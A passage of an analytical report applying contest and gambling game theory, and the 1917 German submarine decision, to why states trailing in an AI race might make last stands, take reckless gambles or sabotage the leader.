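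When the laggard is 2–0 down, losing the next battle means defeat one period from now, and winning it delays defeat by at least one more period. That delay is worth 9 to the laggard, about half its value in the tug-of-war, because a victory here holds the leader in place without pushing it back. The leader's stake is only 17.1, since it would still be 2–1 up if it lost. The laggard wins this battle 26 percent of the time.

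At 2–1, the laggard's stake is still 9, but the leader's has jumped to 171. If the leader lost again, the players would be level, and they would fight so hard over the last battle that each could expect to do no better than if it had conceded. Because the leader is now willing to spend so much more to win, the laggard spends nothing about 95 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent at 2–0, and it wins less than 3 percent of these battles. The leader still spends an average of 4.5, the same as at 2–0. Without the penalty, the laggard would not fight at either score.

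Gelder finds that neck-and-neck races are common when the penalty is large relative to the prize, and that landslides occur when the prize is relatively large. The example behaves in the same way:

- If the prize is 1,000 and the penalty 100, one player wins 3–0 in about 95 percent of races.
- If the prize is 100 and the penalty 1,000, that happens in about 47 percent of races. A laggard that is 2–0 down wins the next battle half the time.

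With a still larger penalty, a laggard that is 2–0 down becomes more likely than the leader to win the next battle. Deng and colleagues similarly summarise Gelder's result as showing that a player that falls behind may drastically outperform the leader if the penalty is severe.

Even with a penalty ten times the prize, however, a laggard that is 2–0 down in the example goes on to win the race only about 1 percent of the time. Its last stand makes the score closer but mostly just delays defeat. That is rational if delay is its goal, but an outside observer could easily mistake the effort for confidence. Laboratory evidence for the theory is mixed. Gelder and Kovenock (2016), in *Dynamic Behavior and Player Types in Majoritarian Multi-Battle Contests*, found that escalation was more common than either last stands or surrender.

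### If defeat threatens survival

Agastya and McAfee apply their model to wars in which one side would survive a defeat and the other would not, such as those of France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam. They treat the weaker side's penalty for losing as growing without limit. The region of the model in which the stronger side can win then disappears. Unless the stronger side wins at once, it loses, because each further step takes more effort than victory is worth to it.

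A finite penalty can also have this effect. In the stalemate described above, where victory is worth 200 and the penalty for defeat is 100, the leader has the larger stake once it is within six steps of winning. If the laggard's penalty is 150, that distance shrinks to two steps. If it is more than 200, the leader does not have the larger stake even one step from victory. The effect depends on whether the laggard stands to lose more than the leader stands to gain.

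The leader can offset this with a lower cost of effort. Halving that cost has the same effect as doubling the value the leader places on victory and defeat. When the laggard's penalty for losing is 150, halving the leader's cost extends its reach from two steps to nine. Agastya and McAfee therefore do not conclude that the side fighting for its existence always wins. A state that trails in AI may care more about the outcome than its rival and still be overpowered because the rival has far more computing power.

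The leader's promises of restraint, which Patell and Guest hope could keep a trailing state from attacking, have a mixed effect in this model. A promise of gentle treatment lowers the laggard's penalty for losing, which weakens its reason to make a last stand but also makes it easier for the leader to press on. If the penalty falls from 150 to 100 and nothing else changes, the leader's reach grows from two steps to six. If the promise also reduces the leader's gain from winning, from 200 to 150, the leader's reach grows only to three. A promise that also limits the leader's gain is therefore more likely to preserve a stalemate than one that only reassures the laggard.

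With the yearly discounting and six-monthly battles assumed earlier, a government that regarded defeat as a loss of $10 trillion would spend up to about $490 billion on the battle one step from defeat. If it regarded the penalty as unlimited because defeat would end the state, it would be willing to spend more than it could raise, so its budget would limit its effort.

How well these results apply to AI depends on whether the trailing state's effort can delay the leader. In these models it always can, because only one player wins each battle and the other fails to advance. But two countries can both train better AI systems in the same year. If the United States or China doubled its research budget when it was about to lose, that would not by itself slow the other's research. The extra spending would help only if the trailing state could catch up in time, or if a narrower gap would stop the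 leader from gaining a decisive advantage. A government that mainly wanted to postpone defeat would get more delay for the same money by slowing the leader directly, or by striking a bargain that gave the leader a reason to stop.

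## When does a player who is behind choose the riskier option?

A player that will lose if everything goes as expected benefits from an option with a wider range of possible results. Choosing it makes sense as long as a bad failure would leave the player only slightly worse off than an ordinary defeat.

Suppose a gambler has $100 and needs $800 by morning to repay a dangerous creditor, so that having $700 is no better than having nothing. On an American roulette wheel, an even-money bet wins 18 times in 38. If the gambler stakes everything on each spin, three straight wins turn the $100 into $800, and the chance of this is about 10.6 percent. If the gambler instead bets $10 at a time until reaching $800 or going broke, the chance of reaching $800 is about 0.04 percent.

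The small bets are the worse choice because the casino keeps on average one dollar in every 19 staked, and small bets add up to more money staked. The gambler who bets $10 at a time stakes about $1,900 in total, while the one who bets everything stakes about $285. In 1965 the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage published a proof that when the odds are against the gambler, no strategy beats "bold play", which means staking everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less.

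When the odds are favourable, a gambler should instead bet the smallest possible amount each time, a result that *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* attributes to Ross. If each bet wins 52 percent of the time, a gambler who stakes $10 at a time turns $100 into $800 about 55 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for bold play. So being short of the target is not enough to justify a gamble. A trailing state that expects to gain on the leader month by month, and has time to do so, should be patient.

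Bold play also assumes that the gambler can bet any sum. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972) showed in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* that bold play may not be the best strategy if the casino caps each bet at, for example, between a quarter and a third of the target. States face similar limits, since a government cannot put ten years of chip production into one training run.

### How a wider spread helps the laggard

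Suppose a laggard has to make up two units on the leader by a deadline. The amount it makes up follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero. The standard deviation measures how widely results vary, with about two-thirds falling within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation is one unit, the laggard succeeds 2.3 percent of the time. With a riskier course that has the same average but a standard deviation of two units, it succeeds 15.9 percent of the time. Even if that riskier course also sets the laggard back half a unit on average, it succeeds 10.6 percent of the time.

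The risky course remains the better choice for the laggard until it lowers the average result by two units, which is the size of the gap. This limit equals the gap whenever the risky course doubles the standard deviation, so a player that is further behind will accept a larger drop in its average result.

The same change lowers the leader's chance of staying ahead, from 97.7 percent when the standard deviation is one unit to 84.1 percent when it is two. If the players are level, a wider spread with the same average does not change either player's chance of winning.

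### When both sides choose their risks

The calculation above treats the leader as passive. In 1986, Bronars became the first to analyse contests in which players choose their risk, according to *Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto, 2025). In his model, the trailing player tends to choose the riskier option and the leader the safer one.

Later models extended this to contests without a fixed deadline. In *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance*, Cabral (2003) gave conditions under which the leader in an endless race chooses a safe technology and the laggard chooses a risky one. He presented this as a formal version of the idea in sport that the laggard has "nothing to lose".

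In *Go for broke or play it safe?*, Anderson and Cabral (2007) studied players who can change the variance of the gap between them but not its average movement. Each player's benefits over time depend on the size of the gap. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when far enough ahead. When the gap is small, both may take risks.

A player who is behind may choose the riskier option because there are limits on what either player can gain or lose. A leader that already enjoys nearly all the benefits of being ahead gains little from a longer lead and loses a lot if the laggard catches up. A laggard that already receives almost nothing has little to lose by falling further behind and a lot to gain by catching up. This argument could fail if second place brings large benefits that a state could still lose, such as a profitable AI industry, because the state would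 then have a reason to be careful even though it is behind.

*Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) models a contest in which neither player can see how the other is doing. In its example, a casino tournament, each player starts with some chips, gambles at unfavourable odds for as long as they like, and has to stop if they run out. Whoever finishes with the most chips wins the prize, and the chips themselves are worth nothing.

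Suppose one player starts with 100 chips and the other with 50. The trailing player has a 38 percent chance of doubling its chips before it runs out, compared with 50 percent at fair odds. In equilibrium, it plays until it has either 100 chips or none, and if it reaches 100, it follows the same strategy as its rival. It wins the contest 19 percent of the time. On average, it loses 30 percent of its chips, and the leader loses 8 percent.

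The leader gambles too, because it cannot see the laggard's chips. If the leader kept its 100 chips, the laggard could stop gambling as soon as it had slightly more. A government that does not know how far its rival has progressed is in a similar position and may be afraid to rely on its lead.

Seel and Strack also found that better odds can lead to larger losses. If both players start with 100 chips and the odds are nearly fair, they lose only about 1.5 percent on average. If the odds are close to hopeless, they stop early and lose about 3 percent. Losses peak between these extremes, at almost 9 percent, when the odds would give a player about a 14 percent chance of doubling its chips. A trailing state may therefore lose more on a gamble with poor odds than on one that is nearly hopeless.

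### Gambling first, then giving up

Discouragement and gambling can both occur in the same contest. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two players who pay a running cost for as long as they compete. At every moment, each chooses between a safe option, which brings steady progress, and a risky one, whose progress is uncertain. Whoever is ahead has a constant chance of winning outright, and a player who drops out cannot return.

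A trailing player that takes the safe option moves at the leader's pace and never catches up, so if it had no risky option, it would quit as soon as it fell behind. When it has one, it gambles until the gap reaches a certain size and then drops out. This holds no matter how low the gamble's average return is, though a worse gamble makes it quit sooner.

To put numbers on this, suppose the prize is worth 100, competing costs 5 a year, and both players discount the future at 5 percent a year. The leader needs two years on average to win. The safe course brings twelve months of progress a year, and the risky course has a standard deviation of six months over a year. Liu's equations then give these results:

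| Average progress per year on the risky course | Gap at which the laggard drops out |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 13 months |
| 6 months | 8 months |
| None | 6 months |

A laggard that is five months behind would thus choose a course that on average makes no progress at all.

When the leader is closer to success, the laggard has more reason to stay in the race but also more reason to give up. The prize is more valuable because whoever is ahead will get it sooner, but the laggard has less time to catch up. If the risky course is as fast on average as the safe one, the laggard drops out when it is 9 months behind a leader that needs ten years on average to win. This threshold rises to 13 months if the leader needs two years, then falls to 11 months if it needs six months and to 7 months if it needs one. A state ten months behind would gamble if its rival seemed two years from success, but give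 up if its rival seemed a month away.

This assumes that a defeated laggard loses only the prize. In Liu's model, adding a penalty for losing has exactly the same effect as enlarging the prize, because the laggard suffers the penalty even if it has dropped out. With a penalty of 100 and a leader that needs two years, the laggard keeps gambling until it is 17 months behind, compared with 13 months without the penalty. Even with a penalty, the laggard gives up once it is far enough behind.

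### When leaders take risks too

In Liu's model, the leader plays safe if the risky course is no faster on average than the safe one. If the risky course is slightly faster, up to about 18 percent in the example above, the leader plays safe while the laggard is close but switches to the risky course when the laggard is about to quit, because a lucky result would drive the laggard out and an unlucky one would still leave a comfortable lead. If the risky course is even faster, both players always take it.

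A leader can also take the same gamble as the laggard to cancel it out. If the gamble turns out the same way for both, the gap between them does not change. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, compares this to a two-boat sailing race in which the leader "covers" the boat behind it.

In his model, two laboratories have fixed budgets and choose between two lines of research. If they choose the same line, both succeed or both fail. The leader therefore wants to choose the same line as the laggard, while the laggard wants to choose a different one, even if it is less promising.

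A one-round example shows how trying to catch up can leave the laggard further behind on average. The laggard is one step behind and has to draw level in this round. One line of research succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. If both laboratories choose the same line, the laggard cannot catch up. If the leader takes the better line and the laggard the worse one, the laggard draws level 20 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.5). If they choose the other way round, it draws level 30 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6). Since neither wants to be predictable, both choose at random. In equilibrium, the leader takes the better line 60 percent of the time and the laggard takes it 40 percent of the time. The laggard draws level 12 percent of the time, but the gap grows slightly on average.

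If the leader could see the laggard's choice before making its own, the leader would always copy it, and the laggard would never draw level. The laggard's chance of drawing level would rise to 20 percent if it could see the leader's choice first. A trailing state that bets on an unusual approach to AI therefore has good reason to hide it.

Cabral's result applies if the two lines are about equally promising. If one is much better, both players choose it. He also suspected that the leader's strategy would be less clear with more than two competitors, because the leader cannot match all of their choices. In *Risk-Taking Tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka found that whether players take risks depends heavily on the size of the lead and how closely their gambles are correlated.

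### When the gamble could end in catastrophe

In the models so far, a failed gamble usually leaves the trailing player no worse off than an ordinary defeat would. The roulette player can lose only the $100, and Seel and Strack's players care only about winning. A state can lose far more if its gamble causes a war or it loses control of a powerful AI system.

Return to the laggard that is two units behind. The risky course, including its average cost of half a unit, raises its chance of winning from 2.3 to 10.6 percent, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. Suppose this course also brings a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, which happens only in cases where the laggard would have lost anyway. The gamble is worth taking if

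8.3% × the value of winning > 5% × the cost of the catastrophe

with both amounts measured from an ordinary defeat. It stops paying once the catastrophe costs more than about 1.7 times the value of winning. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 percent, the limit would be about 8.3 times.

The same calculation for other gaps gives a less obvious result:

| Gap | Chance of winning, safe course | Chance of winning, risky course | Largest acceptable catastrophe (value of winning = 1) |
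|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40.1% | The gamble never pays |
| 1 | 15.9% | 22.7% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 10.6% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 0.8 |
| 4 | Almost 0 | 1.2% | 0.2 |

When the gamble carries no risk of catastrophe, a player that is further behind will accept a worse gamble. Adding a 5 percent risk of catastrophe makes the gamble most tempting at a moderate gap. A player four units behind has little to gain from gambling because it will almost certainly lose either way, but it runs the same risk of catastrophe as a player that is close behind.

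A penalty for losing weakens this restraint. Suppose winning is worth 100 and defeat is worth 0. At a gap of two units, the laggard gambles if the catastrophe is worth more than about −166. If defeat is worth −100, that threshold falls to about −430, because winning now also avoids the harm of defeat, and because a given catastrophe is worse than defeat by a smaller margin. A government that thinks defeat would be as bad as the catastrophe will gamble whenever doing so improves its odds of winning, however likely the catastrophe is. The same may be true of a ruler who would lose power after either outcome, even if one would be worse for the country.

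A penalty discourages gambling only if a failed gamble makes the penalty more likely. With two players, the loser receives the same penalty whether it loses narrowly or badly, so the penalty gives it no reason to avoid losing badly. Gilpatric (2009), in *Risk Taking in Contests and the Role of Carrots and Sticks*, analysed contests with more than two players and found that the organiser can eliminate wasteful risk-taking by adding a penalty for finishing last. A player in the middle then has a reason not to risk falling to last place. A trailing state that expected to keep its security and much of its wealth as the second power would have a similar reason for caution.

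### Less effort and more risk

A laggard can cut its effort and take more risk at the same time. Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion and the laggard's current programme costs $20 billion for a 2.3 percent chance of winning. Continuing it would lose $17.7 billion on average. A reckless project that costs $4 billion and has a 10.6 percent chance of winning would gain $6.6 billion on average. If the laggard switches, it cuts its spending by 80 percent and becomes more dangerous, for example because it saves the money by skipping safety tests.

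In *Tournament rewards and risk taking*, Hvide linked the two choices more directly by letting players choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. In the only equilibrium, they take a lot of risk and make little effort. If luck decides most of the outcome, extra effort adds little to a player's chance of winning, so taking more risk lets both players work less.

This result is for players who start level. Kräkel and Sliwka (2001), in *Risk Taking in Asymmetric Tournaments*, added a gap between them. The players first choose their risk, then see each other's choice and decide on their effort. With normally distributed luck, both make the same effort in equilibrium, so the laggard's chance of winning depends only on the gap and the amount of luck. For a gap of two units, the model gives these results:

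| Standard deviation of the difference in luck | Effort by each player (highest = 100) | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 100 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 73 | 30.9% |
| 8 | 40 | 40.1% |

When luck plays a small part, more risk makes both players work harder because the outcome becomes less certain. Effort peaks when the standard deviation equals the gap between the players, and more risk beyond that point lowers it. If the standard deviation rises from two units to four, both players cut their effort by about a quarter and the trailing player's chance of winning nearly doubles.

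A player that is far behind may have a reason to avoid risk. Kräkel and Sliwka find that if the prize is large enough relative to the burden of effort, this player chooses the safe option, because a gamble would provoke a hard fight that it would probably still lose. When the gap is small, a large prize can instead lead the player ahead to choose the risky option, because that reduces the effort both sides put in. These results depend on each player seeing the other's choice of risk before deciding how much effort to make, so a secret gamble would not provoke the leader in this way.

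This also depends on the laggard knowing that it is behind. Jacober and Santos-Pinto studied players who overestimate their own ability. If both players do so by enough, both choose the safe option, because each expects to win and thinks that more luck would only lower its chances. Effort then has more influence on the result, so they may also work harder than players who judge themselves correctly. Suppose a state is two units behind but believes it is one unit ahead. Raising the standard deviation from one unit to two would increase its real chance of winning from 2.3 to 15.9 percent, but the state would think its chance had fallen from 84 to 69 percent. It would probably keep choosing the safe option until something convinced it that it was behind.

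## Why might leaders gamble when their country would not?

A leader may gamble with a country's future because the two stand to lose different things. If supporters will remove a leader after even a small defeat, a large defeat is little worse for the leader, but the country suffers the extra loss. Political scientists who write about gambling for resurrection usually have this conflict of interest in mind. Economists call it a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for other people, the principals, who cannot fully control what the agent does.

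*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) gives an example from 1971. Henry Kissinger, the US national security adviser, urged President Richard Nixon to put off ending the Vietnam War and withdrawing American troops, so that any bad results would come too late to hurt Nixon in the 1972 election. The delay protected Nixon but kept the country at war for more months.

### Judging a leader by results

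Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analysed foreign interventions, where a head of state usually knows far more than the citizens do. Citizens cannot easily tell whether a lost war was a bad idea or bad luck, so they judge by the result and remove a leader who loses. That threat discourages leaders from starting wars they will probably lose, but it encourages them to prolong or widen a war that is going badly, because removal is the worst penalty citizens can impose and a leader who already expects it risks nothing more by fighting on.

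Suppose a country can make peace now by giving up one province, and its citizens will remove any leader who loses territory. If it fights on, it has a 20 percent chance of keeping everything and an 80 percent chance of losing three provinces. The country would lose 2.4 provinces on average by fighting on, instead of one, but the leader's chance of staying in office would rise from zero to 20 percent.

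The citizens could prevent this by forgiving leaders who make peace early, but leaders would then have less to fear from starting a bad war. The citizens in Downs and Rocke's model also don't know whether their leader is more adventurous or more timid than they are. A harsh rule may be the best they can do, even if it sometimes pushes a leader to gamble.

A new leader may be able to escape the trap by blaming the war on a predecessor. Croco argues in *Peace at What Price?* that the leaders with reason to prolong a war are those culpable for it. A government that inherited a failing AI programme could likewise abandon it more easily than the government that launched it.

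The same conflict can arise between a ruler and the ruler's subordinates. Kedziora and Stone (2009), in *Rulers and Generals*, model a general who knows better than the ruler whether conditions favour an attack. If dismissal brings severe punishment, the general ignores this knowledge:

- A general whom the ruler thinks better than the likely replacement avoids decisive battles, because a defeat could destroy that reputation.
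- A general whom the ruler already blames for earlier defeats attacks even when conditions are bad, because only a quick victory can save the general's position.

Kedziora and Stone think this explains why autocracies make worse military decisions once they begin to lose, and they contrast Hitler's and Churchill's relations with their generals. The head of a national AI programme could be in the same position as the second general. If admitting that the programme cannot catch up means prison, its head has good reason to recommend a reckless project and exaggerate its chances.

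### Why leaders may gamble even if nothing is hidden

Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, show that leaders may gamble even if everybody knows how the war is going. In their model, a leader cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of the "selectorate", the people who decide whether the leader stays. Each member is more likely to support the leader if the war turns out well.

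Suppose the selectorate has 51 members, and we score the outcome of the war from 0 for total defeat to 100 for total victory. An outcome of 40 gives each member a 40 percent chance of supporting the leader, and so on. The leader's chances are then as follows:

| Outcome of the war | Chance of keeping office | Change if the outcome is 10 points better | Change if the outcome is 10 points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
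| 30 | Under 1% | +7 points | Almost none |
| 40 | 7% | +43 points | −7 points |
| 50 | 50% | +43 points | −43 points |
| 60 | 93% | +7 points | −43 points |
| 70 | Over 99% | Almost none | −7 points |

On a graph, these chances form an S-shaped curve, so leaders with no taste for risk itself will still seek or avoid it depending on the outcome they expect. A leader who expects an outcome of 40 has much more to gain from good luck than to lose from bad luck, and so prefers risk. A leader who expects 60 has much more to lose than to gain, and so avoids risk.

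The leader who expects 40 could switch to a strategy with a two-in-three chance of an outcome of 60 and a one-in-three chance of total defeat. The average is still 40, but the leader's chance of keeping office rises from 7 to 62 percent. A gamble can attract the leader even if it lowers the country's average outcome. For example, a 30 percent chance of 60 and a 70 percent chance of 10 lowers the average to 25 but raises the leader's chance of staying in office from 7 to 28 percent.

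Members of the selectorate would be better off if they could promise not to punish a leader who started from a weak position. Goemans and Fey point out that the leader would have no reason to believe this promise, because the selectorate would still want a new leader after a bad outcome.

The winning side can prevent the gamble by offering generous peace terms, but its own leader also has to stay in office. In the model, an offer is possible if one division of the spoils can satisfy both selectorates. Suppose the winning leader needs 50 out of 100 for an even chance of staying in office. If the losing leader needs 40, the winner offers just enough to make the gamble unattractive, and the war ends. If the losing leader needs 67, the total is 117, and the winner prefers to let the loser gamble. Goemans and Fey prove that when the selectorates are large, the result changes where the two needs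 total exactly 100.

### Germany's submarine decision

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to launch unrestricted submarine warfare, which meant sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning, including neutral ones. Germany had tried this twice before and backed down both times after protests, mainly from the United States.

By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders doubted that they could win the war by continuing as before. General Erich Ludendorff, who ran the army with Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg, later wrote that defeat had seemed inevitable if the war lasted. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, the head of the civilian government, thought that great military strokes alone would not win it. According to an Austrian diplomat, the Germans believed that time favoured the enemy and that fighting on after 1917 would offer no hope of success.

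Germany could seek peace, fight on defensively under the existing limits on submarines, or remove those limits. On 12 December 1916 it proposed peace talks without specific terms. The new British prime minister, David Lloyd George, answered on 19 December by demanding "complete restitution, full reparation, effectual guarantees". In practice, the guarantees meant removing the military caste that dominated Prussia, Germany's largest state, so Germany's rulers would have had to give up the power they were fighting to keep.

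The naval staff argued for removing the limits. In a memorandum of 22 December, its chief, Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, estimated that Britain depended on 10.75 million tons of shipping. He forecast that submarines would sink 600,000 tons a month and frighten away a further 1.2 million tons of neutral shipping. He calculated that Britain would lose 39 percent of that 10.75 million tons within five months and have to seek peace before the 1917 harvest, too soon for American entry into the war to make a difference.

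Germany's leaders knew that the United States would probably enter the war. Their ambassador in Washington had warned repeatedly that it would, and Hindenburg summed up a meeting with Ludendorff and Holtzendorff on 8 January by saying "We count upon war with America". Karl Helfferich, the interior minister, had predicted "nothing but catastrophe" the previous August. Bethmann Hollweg had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble with Germany's existence. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what he expected by autumn if Germany did not use its submarines and had to beg for peace from exhaustion.

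Bethmann Hollweg gave way, and a council chaired by the Kaiser approved the campaign on 9 January. It began on 1 February, and the United States declared war on 6 April. The submarines roughly met Holtzendorff's target over the first six months and sank about 860,000 tons in April alone. But Britain did not ask for peace. It grouped merchant ships into escorted convoys, and losses fell. By the armistice in November 1918, about two million American soldiers were in France.

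### Did the German leaders gamble to stay in power?

Goemans and Fey argue that Germany's rulers needed a profitable peace to survive politically. The Social Democrats had become the largest party in the last prewar election. The conservative elite refused to share power with the working class and hoped instead to reward the people with conquered land and make the enemy pay for the war. A peace that brought only higher taxes might lead to revolution. Arthur Zimmermann, the foreign secretary, said in early January that he would be the first to reject the submarine campaign if someone could show him another way to a "reasonable peace".

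British leaders could make a different concession, a reform they were already preparing that more than doubled the electorate in 1918. They were also confident of eventually winning the war. They knew the submarine campaign was likely because officials had warned the cabinet about it on 28 December, but they preferred risking it to offering terms that would have saved the German regime. The model predicts this choice if no division of the spoils can satisfy both sides.

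The documents clearly show that German leaders knew the danger, but they show less clearly whether the campaign was a poor bet for Germany as a whole. If the generals believed Holtzendorff's figures, they may have thought it was the best strategy available. Goemans and Fey reply that Ludendorff privately doubted that submarines could defeat Britain outright and hoped only for a shortage of shipping that would make it accept a "sensible peace". His doubts suggest low expectations, but they do not show that he thought Germany would do better, on average, without the campaign.

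It is also unclear how far the leaders departed from what the public wanted. Some workers' organisations supported war aims that included land for settlement and payments from the enemy. The landowners, industrialists and officers who pressed for the campaign all feared losing their privileges, so the interest at stake was also broader than one person's job.

With hindsight, Germany had good reason to wait. The Russian tsar abdicated in March 1917, six weeks after the submarine campaign began, and Russia left the war the following year. Had Germany kept the United States out until then, it might have negotiated from a much stronger position. Its leaders could not have known this, but their belief that time was against them led them to give up the chance that their position would improve.

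Germany's leaders fared differently after the gamble. Bethmann Hollweg lost office in July 1917 and the Kaiser went into exile in November 1918, but Hindenburg was elected president in 1925. A country's defeat does not ruin everyone who took part in the decision, so some leaders have another reason to accept risks that their country should refuse.

### Which leaders gamble?

Goemans had earlier argued, in *War and Punishment* (2000), that the leaders most likely to gamble are those who face the same severe punishment after a moderate defeat as after a disastrous one. He expected this to depend on the type of regime:

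| Regime | After a moderate defeat | After a disastrous defeat | Likely response to a losing war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | The leader loses office but little else | The leader may also face exile, prison or death | Settle |
| Highly repressive dictatorship | The leader can stay in power by force | The leader loses power and faces punishment | Settle |
| Partly repressive regime that excludes many groups from power | The leader loses power and faces punishment | The same | Gamble |

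He placed imperial Germany in the last group. Its government was not repressive enough to hold down an angry population after an unfavorable peace settlement, but it had excluded so many people from power that its leaders could not expect a peaceful retirement. On this account, a losing leader in such a regime may even raise the country's war aims, because a modest success is no longer enough.

Kedziora and Stone report that Giacomo Chiozza and Goemans found in a 2004 statistical analysis that defeat in war shortens the time in office of autocratic leaders and leaders of mixed regimes, but has no effect on that of democratic leaders. This fits Goemans's claim about mixed regimes but counts against the idea that fear of voters is the main reason for gambling. However, democratic leaders may choose their wars more carefully and therefore lose fewer that matter to voters.

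Chiozza and Goemans found in 2003 that the more likely leaders were to lose office, the less likely they were to start an international crisis. In a later book, they found that leaders were more likely to start conflicts when they feared a coup or revolt, but not when they expected to leave office in an ordinary way. Leaders removed by force are much more likely to be exiled, imprisoned or killed, so fear for their own safety seems to matter more than fear of losing the job.

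Democratic leaders can still give themselves a reason to gamble. Trager and Vavreck find that presidents can control how much public support they would lose by backing down from a threat, at least before fighting starts. Presidents can make this loss so large that they have an incentive to fight wars they will not win. The size of the incentive depends strongly on what politicians from each party say about the president's decision. A president who tells voters that the country must win the AI race, whatever it takes, may similarly lose more support by accepting second place.

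### Three objections

Prospect theory offers a psychological explanation that does not require leaders to have different interests from their country. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they usually avoid risk when they expect gains but seek it when they expect losses. In a 1979 study, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a certain gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80 percent chance of gaining 4,000. Eighty percent chose the certain gain. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent chose the gamble, even though its average loss was higher, at 3,200.

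Both accounts predict that a losing leader takes risks, but they differ about a leader whose job is safe. Prospect theory still predicts a gamble if that leader sees falling behind as a loss, while Goemans and Fey's model does not. Goemans and Fey complain that international relations scholars have struggled to specify the reference point in advance, which makes prospect theory hard to test. Their own model is also hard to test, because nobody can directly observe the outcome a leader needs to stay in power. They accept that their German case, which they chose deliberately, cannot replace a test on many wars.

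Another explanation is that a state may fight because its rival cannot credibly promise to keep a bargain once it becomes stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, which is also the usual explanation for preventive attacks. It can make a gamble reasonable for the whole country, even under a leader with no personal stake. Goemans and Fey reject this explanation for Germany in 1916 because its leaders were willing to restore Belgium under certain conditions and had dropped a demand for control of the Flemish coast, though both concessions would have made Germany harder to defend. Its new demands were mostly for money, raw materials and land.

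The commitment problem looks more serious in AI because the leading state's promises of restraint would be hard to trust. Replacing the trailing state's leader would not help if the state gambles for that reason, but if the leader is gambling to stay in power, a new leader or a safe retirement for the old one might be enough to prevent the gamble.

James Fearon, whose 1995 article on the causes of war shaped this debate, doubted that many leaders seek risk. He compared one who did to a compulsive gambler who would keep betting until the state was gone. A leader who accepted five even bets on the state's survival would have about a 3 percent chance of preserving it. Goemans and Fey reply that Fearon means leaders who seek risk whatever their position, whereas the leaders they describe stop gambling once the outcome is good enough to keep them in office.

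But a leader who keeps losing may never reach that point. Goemans and Fey suggest that Germany took larger and larger gambles: encouraging revolution in Russia in 1915, attacking Verdun in 1916, waging the submarine campaign, and launching the offensives of 1918. Its last gamble was an attempt to send the fleet out for a final battle. Sailors mutinied, and the revolution that the rulers had feared soon followed.

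### A technological race before any war

A leader whose country is losing a war often already has a poor chance of staying in office. In peacetime, a leader can fall behind in AI and still be popular because of low unemployment or a weak opposition. Suppose such a leader has a 70 percent chance of staying in office. A secret attack on the rival's data centres would raise this to 90 percent if it worked and lower it to 20 percent if it failed. The attack would improve the leader's odds only if it were more than 71 percent likely to succeed. For a leader with just a 10 percent chance of staying in office, which success would raise to 60 percent and failure would lower to zero, the attack would need only about a 17 percent chance of success.

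The argument applies only if the race itself threatens the leader's position. The people who decide the leader's fate must know that the country is behind and care enough to act on it. They can see a lost province more easily than a gap between two secret AI systems. A government could also claim to be winning, or point to a popular product as proof. Secrecy would then protect the leader from having to gamble, though a visible shock, such as a rival's sudden breakthrough, could end that protection.

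A leader also has reason to gamble only if there is no safer way to stay in office. Britain's wartime government could extend the vote to more people, and a government that trails in AI could blame its predecessor, raise pensions or sign a trade deal. The state that is ahead could offer access to its technology in a form that the trailing government could present as a success. In Goemans and Fey's terms, the losing leader would then need less from the race.

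A gamble helps a leader only if it can succeed before the leader loses power. An AI project that needs three years would do little for a president who faces an election in one year, but a cyberattack might produce results in weeks. A president who cannot run again has no election to win, but may still gamble to help the party or secure a place in history. The leader must also be able to order the gamble, which is harder if private companies own the most advanced systems and refuse to take part.

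Neither the United States nor China is the type of regime Goemans thought most likely to gamble. American presidents can usually expect to leave office safely, and the Chinese Communist Party has strong means of repression. By his reasoning, the leaders of both should be able to accept a moderate defeat. But a rival's decisive advantage might not count as moderate if Chinese leaders expected it to end the party's rule.

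Finally, failure must leave the leader little worse off than inaction would. This is plausible for a wasteful research programme, but much less so for an attack that could start a nuclear war or an AI system that could escape control, since either might kill the leader too. A leader who expects a coup and execution after losing the race might accept even that risk, but one who expects a safe retirement has strong reason to refuse it.

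## When is it worth attacking the leader's progress instead of catching up?

A trailing state that has stopped trying to catch up may still gain from attacking the leader's progress, even if its government is secure in office and not desperate. Much depends on how far the attack would set the leader back and how the leader could retaliate.

### One unexpected act of sabotage

In the five-step tug-of-war with a prize of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, the laggard stops competing when the leader is one step from winning. Suppose the laggard then gets one unexpected chance to sabotage the leader, after which the contest continues under the old rules. Before the attack, the laggard's position was worth nothing and the leader's was worth 90.

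| Setback to the leader | Gain to the laggard | Loss to the leader | Laggard's new chance of winning the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 | 47.4 | 19% |
| Two steps | 42.6 | 90 | 81% |
| Three steps | 90 | 90 | 100% |

A one-step setback takes away more than half of what the leader expected to gain but is worth nothing to the laggard. It gives the laggard a 19 percent chance of winning the prize, but the laggard would spend the full value of that chance on the battles that follow. A two-step setback gives the laggard the advantage, so it would spend up to 42.6 to cause one. It would spend nothing on another ordinary battle, because winning would move the marker only one step.

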